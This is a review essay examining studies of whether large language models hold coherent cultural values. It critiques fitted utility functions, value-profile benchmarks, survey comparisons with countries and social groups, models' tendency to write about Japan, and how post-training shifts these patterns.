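P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and 1 becoming 84%. If a car had a mean utility of 0.4 and $10,000 had a mean utility of 1.0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the money with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73% of the time.

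The fitted numbers predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, which is the value a consistent decision-maker would give it.

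Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a Boston museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. So the preferences models show in forced choices carry over to free text to some extent, although naming a painting is much simpler than advising someone about her parents.

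They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. But the method gives each of the 500 outcomes its own utility, so it can succeed even if the utilities follow no pattern. A model could prefer that daughters move away for work and that sons marry whomever their parents choose, without contradicting itself. Its utility function would then predict how it compares two listed outcomes in a new pairing, but not how it would judge an outcome that wasn't on the list. The results for gambles connect different outcomes, but through probability rather than through a value such as independence.

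The range of outcomes also makes consistency easier, because hardly anyone will contradict themselves when choosing between a kayak and an asteroid strike. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities correlated highly across seven languages, across different wordings and option labels, and with or without long software logs before the question. Over such a wide range, however, a correlation can be high even if many closely ranked outcomes swap places, and cultural differences are mostly about such outcomes. For example, most people everywhere want both a good job and contented parents, but they differ in how they trade one against the other.

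### Ten models with almost the same profile

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested models on dilemmas much more like the woman's. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit on work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote actions expressing each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers divided these actions into a set of 15,000 four-option questions, called VALACT-15K, and calculated how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value.

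The models' value profiles were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Changing the temperature had no significant effect, and rewording the prompts had only a small one. This is some of the clearest evidence that models share a stable value profile.

However, the correlations compare only ten totals per model. Two models that each chose benevolence in 15% of the questions would match on that value even if they never chose it in the same question. The totals therefore don't show whether the models would give the same person the same advice.

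Huang and colleagues contrast the models' uniformity with the variety among 47 Americans who answered questions from the same set. Correlations between two people's profiles ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Much of this variety may be noise, since each person answered only about 107 questions, and the questions varied from person to person. If someone's true share for a value is 10%, an estimate from 107 answers has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about a quarter of a point for a model that answers 15,000 questions. People were also inconsistent, giving the same answer only 69% of the time when they saw a question twice.

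Averaging over the 47 people removes most of this noise, and their average profile correlated at 0.99 with that of the models. In these dilemmas, the models therefore have the same order of priorities as Americans do on average, but their preferences are stronger.

The options may also have produced some of the agreement. In one scenario, a parent learns that an ex-partner is taking their three-year-old son to a new girlfriend's house to play on a bouncy castle, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The parent can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on how much the boy will enjoy himself, or remind the ex-partner of family traditions. Proposing a meeting sounds reasonable whatever one's values are. If the actions representing one value usually sound sensible and those representing another usually sound overbearing,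 nearly everyone will produce the same value profile.

### Declared values and chosen actions

The same models and people also filled in a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's values, which describes a series of people and asks respondents how much they resemble each one. The values they declared corresponded only weakly to the values behind the actions they chose, with a correlation of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Shen and colleagues also found a weak link between models' survey answers and their ratings of actions.

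The models could usually tell which action expressed which value, so their trouble had another cause. When Huang and colleagues told four of them to pick the action that best reflected a given value, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell slightly when the models had to play a person who held that value. The largest drop was 6.6%, for Gemini on achievement.

Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and acting. With only ten values, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so neither figure is clearly different from zero or from the other. Models and people also had similar profiles on both the questionnaire (0.91) and the scenarios (0.99), so the two tests may give different results whoever takes them. Someone who prizes self-direction, for example, may still think the self-directed action is best in only a few Reddit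 dilemmas.

The models' profiles also differed by type of dilemma. Profiles for relationships and ethics formed one group, and those for work, money and education formed another. A model's advice on the job offer is therefore less likely to predict its advice on the marriage, although the available options also differed between these domains.

### Testing three assumptions

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenge the idea that models have a general cultural alignment that such tests can measure. They identify three assumptions behind the tests. The first, stability, is that a model's alignment doesn't depend on incidental details of the test. The second, extrapolability, is that alignment with a culture on some issues predicts alignment on others. The third, steerability, is that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.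 They test all three assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

The stability test used 180 opinion questions with data from 15 countries. It reversed the order of the answer options and, separately, had the models answer with either a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift in the answers often exceeded the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. That standard deviation comes from real countries, unlike the denominator of Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio.

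The 0.114 threshold is still strict. Each question has four options, so moving an answer by one option is a shift of 0.33, and a model exceeds the threshold if little more than a third of its answers move that far. The result shows that a change of format can make a model look as if it came from another country, but an individual person might fail the same test, since one person's answers vary more than country averages do.

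Khan and colleagues then looked for values in hiring decisions. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to produce 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models rated the letters while the researchers changed four features of the task. The table gives the smallest and largest effects on the ratings. The rows for scale and role use a different formula from the other two, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

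| What changed | Smallest effect | Largest effect | Dimensions with p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 (power distance) | 0.168 (indulgence) | 3 of 6 |
| A scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 (masculinity) | 0.088 (indulgence) | 4 of 6 |
| Acting as hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 (indulgence) | 0.367 (long-term orientation) | 3 of 6 |
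| Giving reasons or not | 0.015 (power distance) | 0.770 (long-term orientation) | 3 of 6 |

Thirteen of the 24 combinations showed a clear effect, and some of the effects were large. Khan and colleagues describe the changes of role as trivial, but of the three role prompts, only the hiring manager's mentions an organisation "focused on improvement and progress". Such an organisation has an obvious reason to prefer a letter with a long-term outlook, and the role had its largest effect on that outlook. Nothing similar explains the effect of asking for reasons.

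### Predicting some dimensions from others

The test of extrapolability comes closest to measuring whether one value predicts another. Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as typical people from 65 countries, with each model covering a fifth of the countries. An algorithm grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then again by their scores on only some of them. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, where 1 means they are identical and about 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

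With only one or a few dimensions, agreement with the full grouping was close to chance. Agreement rose above 0.8 with substantially more dimensions, which is partly inevitable because the full grouping includes the dimensions in the partial one. Hofstede's human data behaved in much the same way. Knowing only how individualist a country is doesn't show which countries it resembles overall, as expected, since six dimensions would be unnecessary if one predicted the rest.

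The result is therefore a good reason not to call a model "Western" based on its individualism score, but it doesn't show that models are less coherent than countries. It also concerns the values models express when playing other people. A test of a model's own values would have to compare its answers on different topics within the same dimension, such as its advice on jobs and on marriage.

To test steerability, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer the 180 opinion questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. They also used software to find a better prompt with worked examples, using half of the questions for training. The average distance between models and countries was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries with the simple prompt, and 1.94 times with the optimised one. They conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a culture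 than models prompted to represent it.

The smaller ratio is less damning than it sounds, because one respondent is usually further from a national average than two national averages are from each other. If individual answers within a country have a standard deviation of 0.3, a real person would also have a ratio of about 2. The larger ratio is hard to believe. If two countries typically differ by 0.114 on a question, a ratio of 6.14 would put the models about 0.7 away from the countries' averages on a scale of length 1. To get that far, a model would have to pick the most distant option on nearly every question. A simple error, such as a reversed scale, might have caused this, and the figure shouldn't count as evidence about culture until someone has ruled that out.

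### Is an American life worth less than a Japanese one?

Khan and colleagues also re-ran one of the most striking results in *Utility Engineering*, which was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues had derived this from utilities for saving different numbers of people, by fitting a curve for each country:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

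If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their lives is e raised to the power of (difference in b) ÷ a. A difference of 2.3 gives a rate of about ten to one when a = 1, and a difference of 0.46 gives the same rate when a = 0.2. A slight preference between nationalities can therefore make a model seem to value them very differently if its choices depend little on the number of lives.

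Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving one person from one country and one person from another, for every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option every time. Khan and colleagues attribute the original result largely to the forced choice.

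Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They found that models often choose "A" regardless of which outcome it labels, and argue that this pattern indicates indifference when the model has to pick one option. GPT-4o, for instance, always chose "A" between a car and $3,000, but consistently chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities more accurate. Mazeika and colleagues also note that a model may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright, so the neutral answers would not surprise them.

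Both results could be right. GPT-4o may consistently favour some countries when it has to choose, but too weakly to do so when it has a neutral option. Or post-training may have taught it to treat all lives as equal, so it chooses the neutral option whenever it can. Khan and colleagues' test can't distinguish these explanations because it always compares one life with one life. If GPT-4o had a neutral option and still chose one Japanese person over five Americans, neither explanation could account for the choice. If it chose the five Americans, the ten-to-one rate would be an artefact of the fitted curves.

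### The same choice in an essay or on Reddit

The robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues changed the wording of a question, its language or the unrelated text before it, but always presented the choice by itself. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) made the choice part of a task. Five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. They could reason briefly before choosing. The study covers more than 1.2 million choices.

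In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having the more interesting culture. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether each model's choices on each trait differed significantly between two contexts, and found that they did in 37% of cases. The rate was also 37% for Llama 3.3 70B, on which they tested two other changes for comparison. Paraphrasing the prompt made a significant difference in 10% of cases, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, the rate expected by chance. Random variation and wording therefore can't explain the effect of context.

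Compared with their own averages, all five models also ranked Global South countries higher when writing a video script and Global North countries higher when given no task. A prompt without a task is therefore just another context, and its results don't show what a model would prefer in others.

Another experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in each context, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The overall order barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Outcomes moved by an average of 2.5 places, though 61% changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The order was most stable for world events, which included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It was much less stable for saving lives in different regions, where the correlation between a model's two most different contexts averaged 0.71 and was 0.42 for Qwen3-30B. Comparisons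 of this kind produced the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives.

Exchange rates also changed with context. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that range is chance, since five estimates would differ even if context had no effect, and rates become erratic when an outcome's utility is close to zero. But context sometimes reversed a serious judgement. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in that region when it was writing a school essay. In three of the other four contexts, it did so for none of the regions.

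Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive. So larger models may have more consistent preferences within one context, as Mazeika and colleagues found, but also change them more between contexts. Perhaps they are better at recognising what each kind of text requires. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their estimate of what the user expected.

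They also had nine models write free text on 100 topics in the five contexts and scored it for emotions and personality traits. The ranking of the models on each trait changed with the context, but the median difference was only 0.3 percentage points. Large shifts in forced choices may therefore correspond to very small shifts in ordinary writing, though emotions and personality traits are not values.

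### Right averages with the wrong structure

Most comparisons between models and countries use averages, which don't show whether answers fit together. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gives the example that people who want religion to play a stronger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The invented figures below show three groups of respondents, each of which answers yes to each question half the time.

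| Respondents | Yes to both | Yes to one only | No to both | How often the first answer predicts the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in a country | 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Runs of model D | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Runs of model E | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Models D and E both match the country's averages perfectly, so only the correlation between answers distinguishes them from the country and from each other. D's answers on religion don't help predict its answers on mothers, while E's predict them better than in any real population.

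Libovický gave 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered the whole survey in one conversation, and he treated repeated conversations as different respondents. For each model and each country, he calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, then measured how far apart these sets of correlations were. Between human populations, this distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

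Across all the set-ups Libovický tried, those with average answers closer to people's tended to have correlations between answers that were further from people's. A Mistral model came closest to Americans' average answers when it reasoned before answering, with a mean squared difference of 0.022, about the same as between some Western countries. Yet the correlations between its answers to different questions were 1.62 away from the American ones, much further than those of any two countries are from each other. They were also too strong overall, at 2.80 on a measure where people score about 1.66.

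This is evidence of coherence in one respect, because the answers within a conversation depended on one another more than people's answers do. But the model could see its earlier answers and may have stuck to them. If it tended to pick high numbers in some conversations and low ones in others, that alone would create correlations between unrelated questions. The method also can't detect coherent values in a model that answers the same way every time, because correlations need variation. It measures how well a model imitates a population, and the models in this test imitated the population's averages better than they imitated the individual people in it.

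### Why models agree with one another

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more similar as the models became more capable. They suggest that this comes from training on much of the same text. But the measured similarity would also increase if the models merely answered less erratically, even if their underlying preferences stayed the same. Suppose two models' underlying preferences correlate at 0.9. If half the variation in each model's measured utilities is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.45. If the noise falls to 5%, it will be about 0.86.

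Questions with an obviously approved answer could plausibly explain why models agree on VALACT-15K, since the average American gave nearly the same profile. Models agree less when no answer is clearly approved. For example, they differed significantly from one another on most of the everyday tasks set by Arunasalam and colleagues. Part of this contrast is due to the measures used, because a test of whole distributions detects differences that a correlation between ten totals misses.

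Dilemmas that divide people evenly would be more revealing, and the woman's may be one. If ten models all advised her to take the job while people split down the middle, popular approval could not explain the agreement, and the models would share a real leaning. That leaning could well come from shared training, but shared training is one way for models to end up with the same values. Whether the leaning counts as a value would still depend on what the same ten models told the man about his marriage.

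## Which norms models fall back on, and why

If ten models all advised the woman to take the job, we still wouldn't know whose norm they were following. Researchers who write that models fall back on dominant norms can mean four things. They may mean the values of Western or English-speaking countries, in which case every model should lean towards her independence. They may mean the values of the developer's country, so that an American model and a Chinese one would give her different advice. They may mean a middle position between all countries, in which case a model would give her career and her parents about equal weight. Or they may mean whatever a model's training has linked most closely with a topic, so that it writes about Japan when asked about family customs, whoever asks.

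### Western values, and which Westerners hold them

The suspicion that models have American values predates ChatGPT. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 texts from several countries that expressed clear values, some of which conflicted with majority opinion in the United States. They noted where GPT-3's output changed a text's values, and whether the new values were closer to American opinion as reported in the World Values Survey.

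Such changes did appear, but the study was exploratory, and its choice of texts made this result more likely. If a text opposes the views of most Americans, almost any change to its message will bring it closer to those views. A stricter test would include texts with typically American values, to see whether GPT-3 preserved their message.

In 2023, Tao and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 questions in English from an international values survey. According to *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the three models were close to Western European countries on a two-dimensional cultural map, and naming a culture in the prompt reduced this bias. Wang, Jiao and colleagues found in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* that when asked questions in languages other than English, GPT models often answered with the holidays, songs,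 values and opinions of English-speaking countries.

Later work has largely confirmed that models' values are close to those of Western countries. Nguyen and Ahmad found this with more recent models, and so did Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, except that Japan was among the four countries closest to the models they tested. The closest countries may therefore have wealth or secular values in common, rather than being Western.

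Country averages also leave open which people within a country a model resembles. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each answered every question 20 times in English, and its most frequent answer counted. For each person, model and question, the researchers then calculated:

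similarity = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of answer options)

Across all the questions that every model answered, the models were on average closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians, with a gap in similarity of 0.09. On a five-point scale, Bulgarians were on average almost half a step further from the models per question than Swedes were.

The gaps between social groups were smaller. Protestants scored 0.05 higher on similarity to the models than Muslims, who scored lowest of any group, and people who felt most comfortable about their household income scored 0.04 higher than those who felt least comfortable. Similarity rose with education and was lower among religious people. People on farms and in the countryside matched the models better than people in big cities did, so this was not simply an urban pattern.

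Differences in social make-up don't fully explain Bulgaria's low score. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country a similar mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, the differences between countries barely shrank. Depending on the model, country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in similarity between individuals, and adding 15 social characteristics raised this to 28% to 43%. More than half remains unexplained, so knowing that someone is a well-paid Swedish Protestant gives only a rough idea of how closely a model's answers match theirs.

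The results also depend on which questions are asked. For most models, country explained much less of the variation on the 21 questions from Schwartz's questionnaire than on the full set. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain some of the gaps on the full set, because most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. The models may therefore resemble Swedes more in their liberal views on particular issues than in general priorities such as security or self-direction. A model could share Swedish views on same-sex couples and still tell the woman to stay with her parents.

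### The values of the developer's country

Wightman and colleagues found that American, European and Chinese models show similar patterns across social groups and countries. This is hard to reconcile with Negru and colleagues' view that each model has the values of its developer's country. Negru and colleagues compared two American models' answers in English with two Chinese models' answers in Chinese, and the models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do on all six of Hofstede's dimensions. For example, the American models agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, which counts as low acceptance of unequal power, while the Chinese models disagreed.

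However, this comparison used only the statements on which the two groups gave different answers. Disagreeing with a statement earned the opposite score from agreeing with it. So if agreement counted as +1 on power distance and only the Chinese models agreed, they scored +1 and the American models scored −1. The two groups' averages are therefore opposites, such as 0.3 and −0.3, except where the two models in a group disagreed with each other. The comparison shows the direction of the groups' differences but not how common they were, because the averages would look much the same whether the groups differed on 20 statements or 200.

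The match in direction is still some evidence. If each dimension were an independent coin toss, all six would match about once in 64 tries. The actual probability of a chance match is higher because one statement can count towards several dimensions, so the six results are not fully independent.

Negru and colleagues converted the scores from their own −2 to 2 scale to a 0 to 100 scale to show them beside the human scores. This linear conversion preserves the direction of the differences but doesn't make the levels comparable, because a converted score of 50 means that a group's answers balanced out, while 50 on Hofstede's scale has no such fixed meaning.

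The results for all the relevant statements, including those the groups agreed on, look quite different. The table shows each model's average when answering in English, with models arranged by similarity instead of country.

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 (US) | Qwen 2.5 (China) | Llama 3 (US) | DeepSeek-R1 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.52 | −0.22 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
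| Masculinity | −0.33 | 0.00 | −0.58 | −0.65 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | −0.74 | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | −0.61 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Each American model is closer to a Chinese model than to the other American one. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 differ by an average of about 0.13 per dimension, as do Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, while two models from the same country differ by about 0.5. If the Chinese models answer in Chinese instead, the American and Chinese averages differ in the expected direction on five dimensions and are almost equal on the sixth. But the average gap between the two groups is only 0.12, compared with 0.44 between models from the same country. With two models per country, a gap that small could easily come from the choice of models.

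Negru and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit the Chinese pattern on power distance, masculinity or indulgence. They suggest that Qwen 2.5's higher power distance score may reflect Confucian respect for authority, while DeepSeek-R1's lower score may reflect socialist equality. Both could then be valid pictures of China. But if high and low scores can both count as Chinese, hardly any result could contradict the claim that models reflect their developers' countries.

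Another weakness is that the four models under test also labelled the statements, deciding which dimensions each was relevant to and which way agreement counted. A wrong label would reverse the apparent difference between the two groups of models, although the labelling doesn't automatically favour either group because the same labels applied to every model. For example, the American models agreed that the United Kingdom should remain in the EU if the only alternative was a hard Brexit. This counted as avoiding uncertainty, but their agreement may just as well reflect a view about Europe.

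Four people checked the labels for 56 statements and confirmed almost 95% of the decisions about relevance. When they scored the statements themselves, their median was fairly close to the models'. But on power distance, individualism and masculinity, the scores of any two raters differed by more than a point on average. The raters had American and European backgrounds, so the check doesn't show how Chinese readers would interpret the statements.

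Sukiennik and colleagues tested the influence of the developer's country by having five American and five Chinese models play people from various countries. Both groups reproduced American values better than Chinese ones, and the Chinese models reproduced American values better than the American models did. This shows that a model from a Chinese developer won't necessarily reproduce Chinese values well. It doesn't directly contradict Negru and colleagues, since a model can play an American well without taking American positions by default.

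### A position between all countries

The same experiment provides the main evidence for a middle position. The ten models answered Hofstede's 24 questions as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. On nearly all the dimensions, the 20 simulated countries fell close together near the middle of the scale, while the real countries' scores were widely spread. Eriksson and colleagues also found this compression in estimates of everyday norms, but here the answers also gathered around a particular point.

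Sukiennik and colleagues call this point a global average culture. However, models could also end up near the middle by choosing "of moderate importance" whenever they are unsure, which takes no knowledge of any culture. The scaling may also have moved scores towards the middle. The researchers say they normalised the models' scores to fit the human scale, but they don't explain how. Without its constant, Hofstede's formula for individualism can give any score from −280 to 280. If they mapped this full range onto 0 to 100, a 100-point difference between two simulated countries would have shrunk to 18 points.

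To see which countries the models reproduced well despite the clustering, they calculated a ratio for each country:

deviation ratio = distance from the country's real scores to the average of all countries ÷ distance from the country's real scores to the models' scores

A model that always gave the average of all countries would have a ratio of 1. The United States had a ratio of 1.99, so the models were about twice as close to its real scores as the average was. Germany, Japan, India and Spain were slightly above 1. The other 15 of the 20 countries were below 1, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh, so the global average was closer to their real scores than the models' answers were. The models therefore represented the United States much better than the other countries, rather than simply reproducing the average of the human data.

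Some newer models also tend to choose the middle of the scale. In the European comparison, Wightman and colleagues found this tendency in Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which also had the two highest overall similarity scores, 0.745 and 0.708. Choosing the middle raises the score because a middle answer is never very far from anyone's. If people spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 is on average 1.2 steps from people's answers and scores 0.76, while one that always answers 5 is 2 steps away and scores 0.60. A high score can therefore mean that a model's answers lie between people's views rather than agree with them. Wightman and colleagues found that people's own tendency to give extreme answers didn't explain the main gaps between groups.

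A middle position is harder to define in free text. One reply to the woman could give equal space to her career and her parents. Another could tell her to do whatever feels right, which sounds neutral but assumes that the decision is hers alone. A scorer might count both as balanced, although the second favours independence.

### What a topic brings to mind

A model can also have a default subject, which is easy to mistake for a default value. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) compiled 1,320 questions about culture, such as what values shape family life. The questions covered 66 topics, from etiquette to commodity markets, and none named a country. The researchers translated them into 24 languages and asked eight models to answer briefly and choose a place themselves. GPT-4o-mini then identified the places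 mentioned in each answer, and was right for 98% of the 264 answers the researchers checked.

The models mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o-mini, and averaged 76% for questions in Indonesian. Among other countries, five of the eight models chose Japan most often and two chose the United States, with a tie for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even in English, the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times, which a simple Western default would not produce.

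The favourite country changed with the topic. The United States ranked above Japan for geography and the economy, Japan fell to third or fourth place for politics and history, and South Korea, which rarely appeared for other topics, was third for media and entertainment. This pattern is more consistent with models associating certain countries with certain topics than with a general preference for Japan.

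A model can choose to write about a country without endorsing its values. It might describe Japanese respect for parents in one conversation and tell the woman to take the job in the next. The study counted the places models chose but didn't score the values in their answers. The counts also don't show how often models would bring up Japan if they weren't asked to choose a place, since they might then answer in general terms.

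Association could still distort other research on free text. If a model answers an open question about family life by describing Japan, it will probably mention duty and respect. A scorer that doesn't distinguish description from recommendation could record duty and respect as the model's own values.

### What changes between training stages

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also investigated when these associations arise by comparing eight open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families before and after post-training, using only the English questions. Base models continue a text instead of following instructions, so the researchers gave them a prompt with worked examples and excluded answers that just copied the example countries.

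Mentions of Japan rose from an average of 148 per base model to 341 after post-training, and mentions of the United States from 299 to 343. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that post-training concentrates answers on both countries. But most of the average increase for the United States arose because post-trained models gave more usable answers. Base models failed to give one to an average of 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for post-trained models. Per 100 usable answers, mentions of the United States fell from about 28 to 26, while those of Japan rose from about 14 to 26. The effect also varied widely between models. Post-training raised mentions of the United States from 146 to 580 in Mistral 7B, but reduced them from 606 to 386 in the largest Qwen model.

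Mentions of China are the best evidence in these results for an effect of the developer's country. After post-training, they fell in all five models from outside China but rose in all three Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops. The Qwen counts rose from 32 to 310, from 35 to 140 and from 67 to 192. Before post-training, Qwen mentioned China no more often than the other models. Mistral shows no such effect. Its developer is French, but its mentions of France fell from 41 to 18. The Qwen counts measure only how often the models mention China, so they don't show that the models hold Chinese values.

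OLMo's developers, who release a family of open models, also publish a version from partway through post-training. This version has had supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example replies, but not the later stages, which adjust it further using ratings or other rewards. The two OLMo 3 models below share a base model.

| Model | Japan, base | Japan, after fine-tuning | Japan, final | US, base | US, after fine-tuning | US, final |
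|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 130 | 163 | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61 | 361 | 221 | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35 | 395 | 478 | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 35 | 453 | 386 | 186 | 213 | 289 |

The largest changes came with supervised fine-tuning. Some of the increase again reflects missing answers, since the OLMo 3 base model gave no usable answer to 608 of the questions. But missing answers can't explain why the base model mentioned Japan a fifth as often as the United States, while the final OLMo 3 7B mentioned Japan almost three times as often as the United States. Fine-tuning can also make a model's most common choices even more common, but that alone probably wouldn't reverse which of the two countries it mentions more.

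Base and post-trained models received different prompts, which could have affected the results. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues therefore gave three of the final OLMo models the base-model prompt. The answers changed somewhat, but Japan and the United States remained prominent.

This is good evidence that post-training can change which countries a model writes about, and that in OLMo most of the change happens while it learns from example replies. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not examine those replies, so we don't know what in them causes the change. The examples may include many answers about Japan, or they may teach a cautious style that favors well-known, uncontroversial examples.

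The comparison of training stages also covers only one of the four defaults, the one least related to values. None of these studies traced a model's preference for independence, its resemblance to Swedes or its middling answers through the stages of training. Kovač and colleagues compared base and tuned models, but they examined how stable the models' priorities were, not which values the models favoured.

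### Causes that researchers have only inferred

The usual explanation for the Western lean is pre-training text. Johnson and colleagues point out that over 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English, the first language of about 5% of the world's people. French came next with 1.8%. Internet access also limits who can contribute, and they cite rates of about 29% of the population in Africa and 97% in Northern Europe.

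These figures make a Western lean plausible, but they don't show that the training data causes it. To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text and compare their answers. The share of English text also overstates the share written by Americans or Britons, because some of it comes from places like Lagos or Mumbai.

Sukiennik and colleagues found that countries whose main language accounts for more of the web had higher deviation ratios, as did countries with a larger GDP. Much of both correlations comes from the United States, which is far ahead of the other 19 countries on all three measures. The correlations therefore add little to the finding that the models reproduce American values best, and they can't separate the effect of web text from that of wealth.

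In the Japanese-culture study, answers in languages with more text on the web mentioned a wider range of countries, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 24 languages. In Assamese, which makes up 0.0025% of the web archive used to measure this, 83% of the mentions were of the language's own country, compared with 31% for English. A shortage of training text may narrow the range of answers. But the language's own country may also be a good guess, because someone asking in Assamese almost certainly has ties to India, while someone asking in English could be from anywhere.

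When developers keep their training data secret, it is hard to trace even a clear difference between models to pre-training. *Camellia* (2025), a test of cultural bias in Asian languages, asked models to choose names and other items that fit a cultural context. The largest Qwen 2.5 model did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The researchers suspect that it saw more relevant text in pre-training, but they could not check because Alibaba has not published the data. Their explanation is still possible even though Qwen's base models rarely mention China, because a model can know a lot about China without choosing it as an example in English.

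Negru and colleagues think post-training is the more likely source of a developer's national values, because the scale and diversity of web data make it unlikely that developers have manipulated it much. But web data can favour some countries without being manipulated, as the 93% share of English in GPT-3's training data shows. Their results can't show which stage is the source, since all four of their models had already been through both pre-training and post-training.

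The similarity between models and better-off Europeans could have several causes. Educated people may write more of the text that models learn from, or developers may choose example replies and rules that reflect the views of educated professionals. Wightman and colleagues found that people who spend the most time online matched the models better than average, as they would if heavy internet users had written much of the training text. But people who spend little or no time online also matched better than average, which this explanation doesn't predict.

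The preferences of annotators, the people who rate replies during post-training, are the least tested of the proposed causes. None of these studies varied who the annotators were. Most of the increase in OLMo's attention to Japan came before the stages that use ratings, which suggests that ratings are not the main cause, but this may not hold for values.

Researchers could test this by having people in Jakarta and Boston rate the same pairs of replies to family dilemmas, then training one copy of the same base model on each group's ratings. They would then ask both copies for advice on new dilemmas, including the woman's. If the two groups preferred different replies but both copies still told her to take the job, the annotators' preferences could not be the main cause of that advice.

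## What is represented inside the model

The results so far concern what models write or choose. With open models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also record the activations (the numbers the network computes while producing a reply) and change them to see the effect.

Suppose the woman mentions that she lives in Jakarta, and the model advises her to stay. Researchers might be able to read information about Indonesian families from the network's numbers. They might also find that the network uses this information, so that removing it changes the advice. Neither finding would show that the model itself favours family duty.

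### Ways to read and change activations

A network processes text in layers. At every token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and each layer adds to it:

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's state separately, and earlier research suggests that models retrieve many facts in this step.

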